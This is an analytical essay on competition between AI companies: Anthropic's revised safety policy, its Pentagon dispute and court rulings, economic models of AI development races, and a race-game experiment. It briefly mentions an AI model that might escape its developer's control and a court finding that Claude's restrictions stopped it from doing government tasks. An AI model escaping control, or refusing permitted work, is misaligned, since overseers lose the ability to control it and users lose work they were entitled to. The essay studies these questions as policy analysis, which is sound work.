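A promise to pause is also most useful when it is hard to keep. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to get free when he heard the Sirens. A company that expects a rival's progress to tempt it to break its promise has the same reason to bind itself in advance, unless it believes that breaking the promise would be the right decision.

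The policy's history is some evidence that a company can help by acting alone. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first version, as it had hoped they would. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping work on a model, and nobody knows whether rivals would have joined Anthropic in a pause.

Anthropic's leadership decided to rewrite the policy. Under its rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The policy is voluntary, so the company didn't need a regulator's permission.

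### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon dispute is much better documented because it went to court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts, many of them from emails and sworn statements.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

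Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, so requiring only that uses be lawful was too weak a limit. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept these terms.

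Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not have enforced them through the software, because once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon, it could not see how the military was using the model, change it or switch it off. The two sides were arguing over a deployment decision, namely whether the developer or the deployer should choose the safeguards.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day the new safety policy came out. The policy didn't give Hegseth anything he had asked for, because it covers catastrophic risks and a separate document sets limits on customers. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger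 to national security, or possibly treat it as essential instead and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

On February 26, Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### What the government did, and who took the work

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. Congress had created the label Lin examined because an adversary might sabotage military systems.

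OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Judge*. The deal covered classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios reported that critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. In January, Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so OpenAI probably accepted some version of the language Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI and the Pentagon also described a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

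Anthropic stood to lose much more than the contract. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about the relationship. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. Some members of the public evidently rewarded Anthropic for refusing, although consumer downloads may not make up for the loss of large contracts.

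### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had applied the label under two laws. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the punishment included the president's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with the company. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and misused the supply chain law.

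Lin relied heavily on the timing. Officials had recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally applied the label, the Pentagon's lead negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin thought officials who truly feared sabotage would not have pursued a new contract or discussed working with the company.

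On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in the case about the other law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. The judges voted two to one to uphold the label, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

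The two courts therefore disagree about the government's motive, and both may be partly right. The Pentagon had wanted the contract term for months, which supports the appeals court's view, but that doesn't explain a ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the D.C. case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the court will probably agree to do so.

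Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, so Anthropic's rivals could have taken the work even if Anthropic had won completely.

### "If we refuse, someone else will"

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is a version of the old argument that if a rival will do the work anyway, a company that refuses loses the contract and changes nothing. Kaplan defends the new safety policy with an argument of the same form, about pausing rather than refusing a contract.

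The argument holds only if rivals can do the work about as well and about as soon. They must also be willing to do it on terms no safer than the company that refuses could have obtained by staying, and the refusal must not make them less willing.

The Pentagon was able to replace Claude, but slowly. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the military's general AI portal only on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had planned to remove Claude by the end of August but missed that date because so many systems used it, including the Maven platform for sorting and analyzing intelligence. By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's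 products, according to a Korean article based on BBC reporting (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

OpenAI signed within hours, but the full replacement took about seven months. The delay matters less because the military could keep using Claude for most purposes in the meantime. The government's interest in Mythos is stronger evidence that rivals could not fully replace Anthropic. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos weeks after Hegseth called Anthropic a risk.

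The contracts also don't show that anyone has used a rival's model for the two purposes Anthropic refused. If Amodei was right that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, similar models from other companies may have been too. In that case, "someone else will" would be true only in the sense that a rival would sign the contract, even though its model couldn't yet do the work safely.

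The evidence on willingness favors Hegseth. OpenAI could hardly have negotiated a deal for classified networks in a few hours, so it was probably willing before Anthropic refused. Google and xAI also expanded their work with the Pentagon. But some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case. If enough employees had threatened to leave, the companies might have been less willing.

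The refusal may also have made other companies either more willing or less willing to accept the two uses. It drew public attention to them, which made it more embarrassing for a rival to accept them openly. But the government then punished Anthropic, which showed every other supplier the risk of refusing. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. Some of the pressure on OpenAI and Google therefore came from the government's power to punish suppliers, and not only from competition between AI companies.

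Even if rivals were able and willing, it wouldn't follow that Anthropic should have agreed. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm. Someone who cares only about the outcome would tell him to accept, but Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons.

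When Anthropic changed its safety policy, it reasoned about outcomes and wrote that what matters is the combined risk from all developers. It reasoned more like Williams when it refused the Pentagon contract. It said giving up the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values", even though it knew others were ready to take its place. These positions are compatible if Anthropic thinks it would itself be doing wrong if a customer used Claude to kill or spy, whereas training a risky model in a race only adds a little to a danger others would create anyway. But critics of the new policy could fairly reply that a catastrophe caused by Anthropic's model would also be Anthropic's doing, even if its rivals were close behind.

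Anthropic may also have chosen differently in the two cases because it stood to lose different things. The Pentagon's threats put a large part of its revenue at risk, but it could keep developing models and selling them to everyone else. A long pause in training would have threatened its place among the leading developers. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept heavy losses to keep a safeguard, but not that it would fall behind its competitors to keep one.

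## Economic models of rival AI firms

Anthropic gave up a large contract to keep a safeguard, but it would no longer promise to pause once a rival had caught up. The two decisions differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. In a model, economists can change one factor at a time, such as the value of a lead or the damage from an accident, and work out how each firm would respond.

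### A market worth 100

The numbers in this example are invented. Tilbury and Marsden, the two imaginary makers of invoice-paying software, compete for a market worth 100. A firm that deploys now has a 30% chance of an accident that costs it 100, so it expects to lose 30. Waiting for more tests cuts the chance to 10% and the expected loss to 10. If only one firm deploys now, it gets 80 of the market and the other gets 20. If they deploy at the same time, each gets 50.

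| | Marsden deploys now | Marsden waits |
|---|---|---|
| Tilbury deploys now | 20 each | Tilbury 50, Marsden 10 |
| Tilbury waits | Tilbury 10, Marsden 50 | 40 each |

If Marsden waits, Tilbury earns 50 by deploying now and 40 by waiting. If Marsden deploys, Tilbury earns 20 by deploying and 10 by waiting. Tilbury therefore deploys now whatever it expects Marsden to do, and Marsden does the same. Each earns 20, but would have earned 40 if both had waited.

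If the cost of an accident doubles to 200, both firms wait. If Marsden waits, Tilbury earns 20 by deploying and 30 by waiting. If Marsden deploys, Tilbury loses 10 by deploying and breaks even by waiting. Both firms also wait if an accident still costs 100 but a lone first mover takes only 60 of the market. Tilbury then earns 30 by deploying and 40 by waiting if Marsden waits, or 20 by deploying and 30 by waiting if Marsden deploys.

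In the original example, deploying now wins Tilbury 30 more of the market than waiting would but adds only 20 to its expected accident costs, so it deploys early. Doubling the cost of an accident raises the added cost from 20 to 40, and shrinking the first mover's share lowers the market gain from 30 to 10.

Tilbury counts only the losses it bears itself. If an accident did 200 of damage but half of it fell on outsiders, Tilbury would lose 100, as in the original example, and would deploy now.

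### Waiting for a rival to go first

A firm that waits can also see what happens to a rival that releases first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this with two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which. If a firm releases an unsafe product in the first period, the product causes an accident, and the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws it. A firm that waits can run private tests, which catch an unsafe technology only some of the time. Many AI products are built on similar AI models, so if one firm's product turns out to be unsafe, the other's probably is too.

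In the interesting cases, an early release loses money on average in the first period, so a firm would release early only to gain market share or to learn something.

Suppose first that tests always catch an unsafe product, so firms learn nothing extra from an early release. Two firms that wanted to maximize their combined profit would both wait, but competing firms may not. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the technology is unsafe, the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, and an accident costs a firm as much as a monopolist would earn in one period. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, both firms release early if a first mover keeps 80% of the market, and both wait if it keeps 60%. If it keeps 70%, each firm does best by doing what the other does. Choi and colleagues call an early release by both firms in this situation a race driven by FOMO (fear of missing out).

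A race of this kind should be easier to stop than the one in the example. Once both firms are waiting, neither gains by going first, so it might be enough for each to convince the other that it will wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tilbury would deploy even if it were certain that Marsden would wait.

The opposite problem appears when tests are weaker. Suppose the technology has a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, a first mover keeps 60% of the market, and a monopolist would earn 100 in one period. A firm that goes first then expects to make 4, while the rival that watches it expects to make 16. If neither goes first, each expects about 7. Both therefore wait, even though their combined profit would be 20 if one went first and only 14 if neither did.

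The firms wait longer than would maximize their combined profits, but not necessarily longer than is best for the public. Accidents also hurt outsiders, and Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large, it is usually best if neither firm releases early.

Google's experience with Bard fits part of this account, since Google learned from ChatGPT that people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes. But Google may have held back its own chatbot for other reasons, and there is no evidence that it was waiting for a rival to test the market.

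In the model, making firms pay for more of the damage can correct their tendency to ignore harm to others, but each firm still has an incentive to take customers from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest also reducing the first-mover advantage or, where that is impractical, regulating releases directly. They also find that a race can be more likely when the firms use similar technologies. If their products are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe, a firm whose product proves safe will probably face a competitor later, which makes an early lead more valuable.

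### An accident that ruins everyone

In the example, each firm pays only for its own accidents. But many people who worry about the most powerful AI fear a disaster that would hit everyone, including the rivals of the firm that caused it.

Suppose an accident at either Tilbury or Marsden costs each firm 100. If both deploy now, each earns 50 in the market but expects to lose 30 from its own accidents and 30 from its rival's, for an overall loss of 10. A firm that waited while the other deployed would expect to lose 20, and one that left the market would expect to lose 30, because its rival's accidents would still affect it. Both firms therefore deploy, even though each would expect to make 30 if both waited.

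Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

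The model could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, and why some ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each to cut safety. An executive in the model can sincerely give such a warning and still race, but this doesn't establish that any particular executive is sincere, since warnings about a powerful product also advertise it.

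The first formal model of an AI race was *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

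A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its value for a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

safety = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

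In this model, a team that cuts safety suffers for it only if it wins. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so expects less harm from cutting safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous, because firms shift resources from safety to speed.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few firms, it can still lower the risk of disaster because they also spend more on safety. Restricting access to computer chips could therefore make a race between two or three firms slower but more dangerous.

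### Seeing what a rival is doing

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information usually makes a race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the teams know their own capabilities, and stays at two thirds if they also know each other's. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader cuts safety just enough that it is not worthwhile for the runner-up to cut more and overtake it. If the two are nearly level, the leader takes almost no precautions.

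In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can stop racing because they can see each other. They advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. If either firm keeps developing, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk may grow as the technology advances. Each firm weighs the extra profit from going further against the extra risk of losing everything. While the risk is low, it continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

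The heads of two AI companies have expressed this preference. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favor a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the firms in the model can end the race without an agreement. Suppose two firms, Tilbury and Marsden, reach the point at which each would stop if the other did. If Tilbury stops, Marsden sees this and stops too. Tilbury can predict this, so it can stop without fear of being left behind. The firms may still go further than a monopolist would, but they eventually stop.

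This no longer holds if the firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, Tilbury gains too little by stopping first, and the firms may race until a disaster occurs. With a short delay they do stop, but later than they should, because each would prefer to stop second. The firms also race until disaster if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that would never stop. With a moderate amount of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping first.

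The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they model different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose a safety level once, while in *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn that a rival has stopped and can respond. A company mostly learns from published test scores how close its rivals are, which may make it hurry. If an inspector can confirm that a rival has stopped training, the company has a reason to stop too.

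*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause AI development and restart it. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI capabilities are ahead of it. The paper examines whether the firms will choose pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety research can keep up.

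Suppose that working at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that a rival working at full speed lowers them by 10%, and that safety research can keep up when development runs at half speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms get. The outcome then depends on the size of that risk.

| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety research | What the firms do |
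|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Race |
| 5% to 10% a year | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% a year | Pace, since racing regardless no longer pays |

The 5% is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. The 10% is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. Between these figures, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to do so alone.

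When the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%, the firms race because both prefer it to pacing, so rivalry is not the main problem. The firms count only their own lost profits, but most people outside them would be alarmed by a 4% yearly risk of a disaster that ends the industry and perhaps does much wider harm.

In the middle range, secrecy can prevent pacing. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival finds out, and it gains more the longer it can hide its progress. Pacing can then last only if rivals discover hidden models quickly enough. Such delays occur in practice. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an evaluation group such as METR work inside the company. Openness doesn't guarantee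 pacing, however, because even with very short delays, the firms in the model may still race if each expects the other to.

### Customers who punish accidents

Competition has a better effect on safety in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). The paper models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, for example, the agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the agency and the supplier can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

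The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The more similar the agencies' services are, the more customers it can take. A single owner of all the agencies would gain nothing from moving customers between them, so it would spend less on safety.

The supplier has weaker incentives to invest in safety because its work benefits every agency that uses its AI model, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. It may therefore spend too little. In the main version of the economic model, the supplier pays nothing when an accident happens, but Tsoy finds a similar result when it is liable. A legal minimum for safety raises spending, although a very strict one might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

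The good result for the agencies depends on accidents harming them. If neither travelers nor regulators ever found out that the advice was wrong, an agency would have little reason to prevent such errors. Tsoy also limits the analysis to small errors that more training makes rarer. It therefore doesn't cover a disaster that puts every company out of business, after which none could learn from the damage to its reputation.

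In the market worth 100, the first mover would win a smaller share if customers could see how safe each product was. If enough of them were willing to wait for a better-tested product, Tilbury might win 60 instead of 80 by going first, and both firms would wait.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up companies' AI development, which none of the previous models shows. In the model, three labs are developing AI during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at one lab would ruin all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning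 a commercial prize.

When the three labs race, they use half their computing power for this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them to the pace that is best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer a month's delay must make development before a lab will accept it. The answer for a racing lab is

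Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later), κ is how much an earlier finish improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, a racing lab slows down only if a month's delay cuts the total risk by about 8.3 percentage points, on a scale that adds up the risk from each month. Under the common rule, the figure is only 0.25.

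Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from impatience and 0.5 from an externality, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize.

Gan's model attributes about nine-tenths of the problem to competition for the prize, but the evidence for that share is limited because, as Gan acknowledges, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The contest had to account for any speed that the other two causes did not explain.

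The contest's share also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe. Removing it after the externality closes only 39%, because each problem makes the other worse. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%. The contest probably matters a great deal in a race this fast, but the model can't determine its exact share.

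Adding labs also speeds up this race. Two labs take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. If all the labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall short of this because they come late, leave out private research and also help foreign rivals.

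Gan also compares restraint by a single lab with a common rule. The comparison bears on a claim by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that it wouldn't help anyone if the company alone stopped training models. If one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. On these figures Kaplan is wrong, since an 18-point reduction would help a great many people.

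Gan assumes that each lab creates a third of the danger, so one lab can remove some of it by slowing down. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm's technology, so a firm that stops while its rival continues prevents nothing, as Kaplan argues. Which assumption is right depends on the kind of disaster. A hacker could steal a dangerous model from any of three labs, so having fewer such models would help, whereas a danger that appears only at a new level of capability depends on the first lab to reach that level.

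### Applying Gan's model to the White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed. In the model, each lab would still gain as much from speeding up as it did before the accord, so the accord doesn't slow the race.

Audits could still make development safer by pushing labs to use more of their computing power for safety. If every lab raised this share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would cancel part of the benefit by putting all their remaining computing power into faster research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

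Gan is right that the accord leaves the reward for speed in place, but the model may underestimate the effect of audits. Each lab in it chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so it can't respond when an audit shows that a rival has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that rivals come to stop without an agreement by responding to each other in this way. Audits would help with this only if they covered the pace of development and rivals saw the results, which the accord doesn't require companies to publish.

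### Why the results differ

| Model | Who pays for an accident | Number of firms | Can a firm respond to its rivals? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | Any number | No, each chooses once | Usually less safety |
| Choi and colleagues | The firm responsible, and the public | Two | Yes, after the first period | Early release, or too much waiting |
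| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone | Any number | No, each chooses once | More speed, less safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Both firms | Two | Yes, once it notices | Late stopping, or a race to disaster |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Both firms | Two | Yes, once it notices | Racing or pacing, depending on the risk |
| Tsoy | The business that used the model | One supplier, several users | Only to earlier choices | More safety among users |
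| Gan | Every lab | Two or more | No, each keeps one speed | A much faster race |

The models disagree most sharply because they make different assumptions about who bears the losses from an accident. In Tsoy's market, a careless travel agency bears the losses from its own accidents and loses business to its rivals. In a race where one disaster ruins everyone, a careful firm protects its rivals as much as itself but pays for all of its precautions. Competition for customers therefore increases safety in Tsoy's market and reduces it in the race.

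The same company can face both situations. When OpenAI decides how well to prevent ChatGPT from giving bad travel advice, its situation is close to Tsoy's market, although it supplies the model as well as the chatbot. When it decides whether to train a model that might escape its control, its situation is closer to the race. Its release of GPT-4o fits neither well. The alleged harm fell on individual users, other customers could hardly have foreseen it, and the first of the lawsuits described earlier came more than a year after the launch. A cost that comes so late, and may never have to be paid, probably does little to delay a release.

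More competitors usually increase the danger in these models, but there are exceptions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. A merger between AI companies might make a race safer, but it could also weaken the competition that makes Tsoy's travel agencies careful.

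### One decider in each firm

In all these models, a firm, team or lab is a single decision-maker with one set of aims. The AI system makes no choices, and competition affects the outcome only by changing what each firm gains or loses. These simplifications make the mathematics manageable but leave out much of what happened in the real cases.

Suppose Tilbury's sales director earns a commission on market share and pays nothing for accidents. When an accident costs the company 200, Tilbury does better by waiting, but the director prefers to deploy because deploying wins 80 of the market instead of 50 if Marsden waits, and 50 instead of 20 if Marsden deploys. If the director has the final say, Tilbury deploys now, and raising the company's accident costs won't change that unless the director bears some of them. A safety engineer who gets the blame for accidents and no share of the sales would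 always prefer to wait.

OpenAI's safety testers and its leaders seem to have disagreed in roughly this way over GPT-4o. A model with a single decision-maker would show only the launch date. It couldn't show the fallback the testers had arranged, or what might have happened if they could have vetoed the launch. It would also leave out employees who threaten to leave and directors whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints.

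Firms in these models also understand their situation better than real companies do. They usually know the odds of an accident and the value of a lead, even when they don't know what a rival is doing. Sam Altman overestimated the threat from Gemini 3, and Anthropic overestimated its lead with Mythos. An executive who wrongly believes a rival is about to take 80% of the market will hurry even if the true figure is 60%. Researchers can observe how people handle such pressure in a laboratory race game, but they can't derive a particular executive's beliefs from an equation.

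## Experiments on rivalry with people and language models

Researchers use race games to observe how people respond to a rival, whereas economic models rest on assumptions about how firms respond. Researchers have also had language models play the same game, and have trained models to compete for customers, voters and readers. None of these experiments involved a real AI company, and most used small payments or simulated markets.

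### The rules of the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose Safe development, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. They choose at the same time and then see each other's choice. Each player also earns points for the round:

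| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds and nobody knows in advance when it will end. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points. If the players are tied, each gets 50.

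Unsafe choices carry no penalty until the race ends. The winner then risks a setback that wipes out all of their points, including the prize. The risk is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60% and the winner chose Unsafe in half the rounds, the risk is 30%. After a tie, each player faces a risk based on their own choices. A player who loses the race faces no risk, however often they chose Unsafe.

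Suppose Tilbury and Marsden, the imaginary software companies, play with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Round | Tilbury | Marsden | Tilbury's points | Marsden's points | Total steps, Tilbury and Marsden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 and 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 and 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5 and 5 |
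| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 and 6 |

If the race ends here, Tilbury wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. It chose Unsafe in three of five rounds, so it has a 36% chance of losing everything, which makes its expected score 69.4. Marsden keeps its 6.6 points. If Tilbury had chosen Safe in round 5, the two would have tied with 57 points each and a 24% risk of losing them, for an expected score of 43.3 each. Tilbury's last Unsafe choice therefore raised its expected score by 26 points and lowered Marsden's by almost 37.

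Over a whole race, the better policy depends on the maximum risk and on the rival. The table shows what a player can expect to earn if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

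When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better with Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, a player who makes the same choice every round does better by matching a rival who always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. But a player who knows that the rival will always choose Safe can do better by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single choice wins the prize by half a step at a risk of 10%.

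### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and included 338 of them in their main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. Each participant received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their points. The prize of 100 points was worth £2.

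The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this choice did not predict how they played.

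When the maximum risk was only 10%, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This suggests that people paid some attention to risk, but the comparison is weak. The researchers added the 10% version later and ran it with different people, 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in how often people chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

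The rival's last move predicted people's choices much better. In an analysis that controlled for the player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed,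 which makes a chance finding more likely.

### From paid volunteers to companies

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen Unsafe less often without one. Unsafe paid more in every round, so even a player who ignored the rival had a reason to choose it. A version in which some people raced alone against a deadline would come closer to measuring the effect of rivalry.

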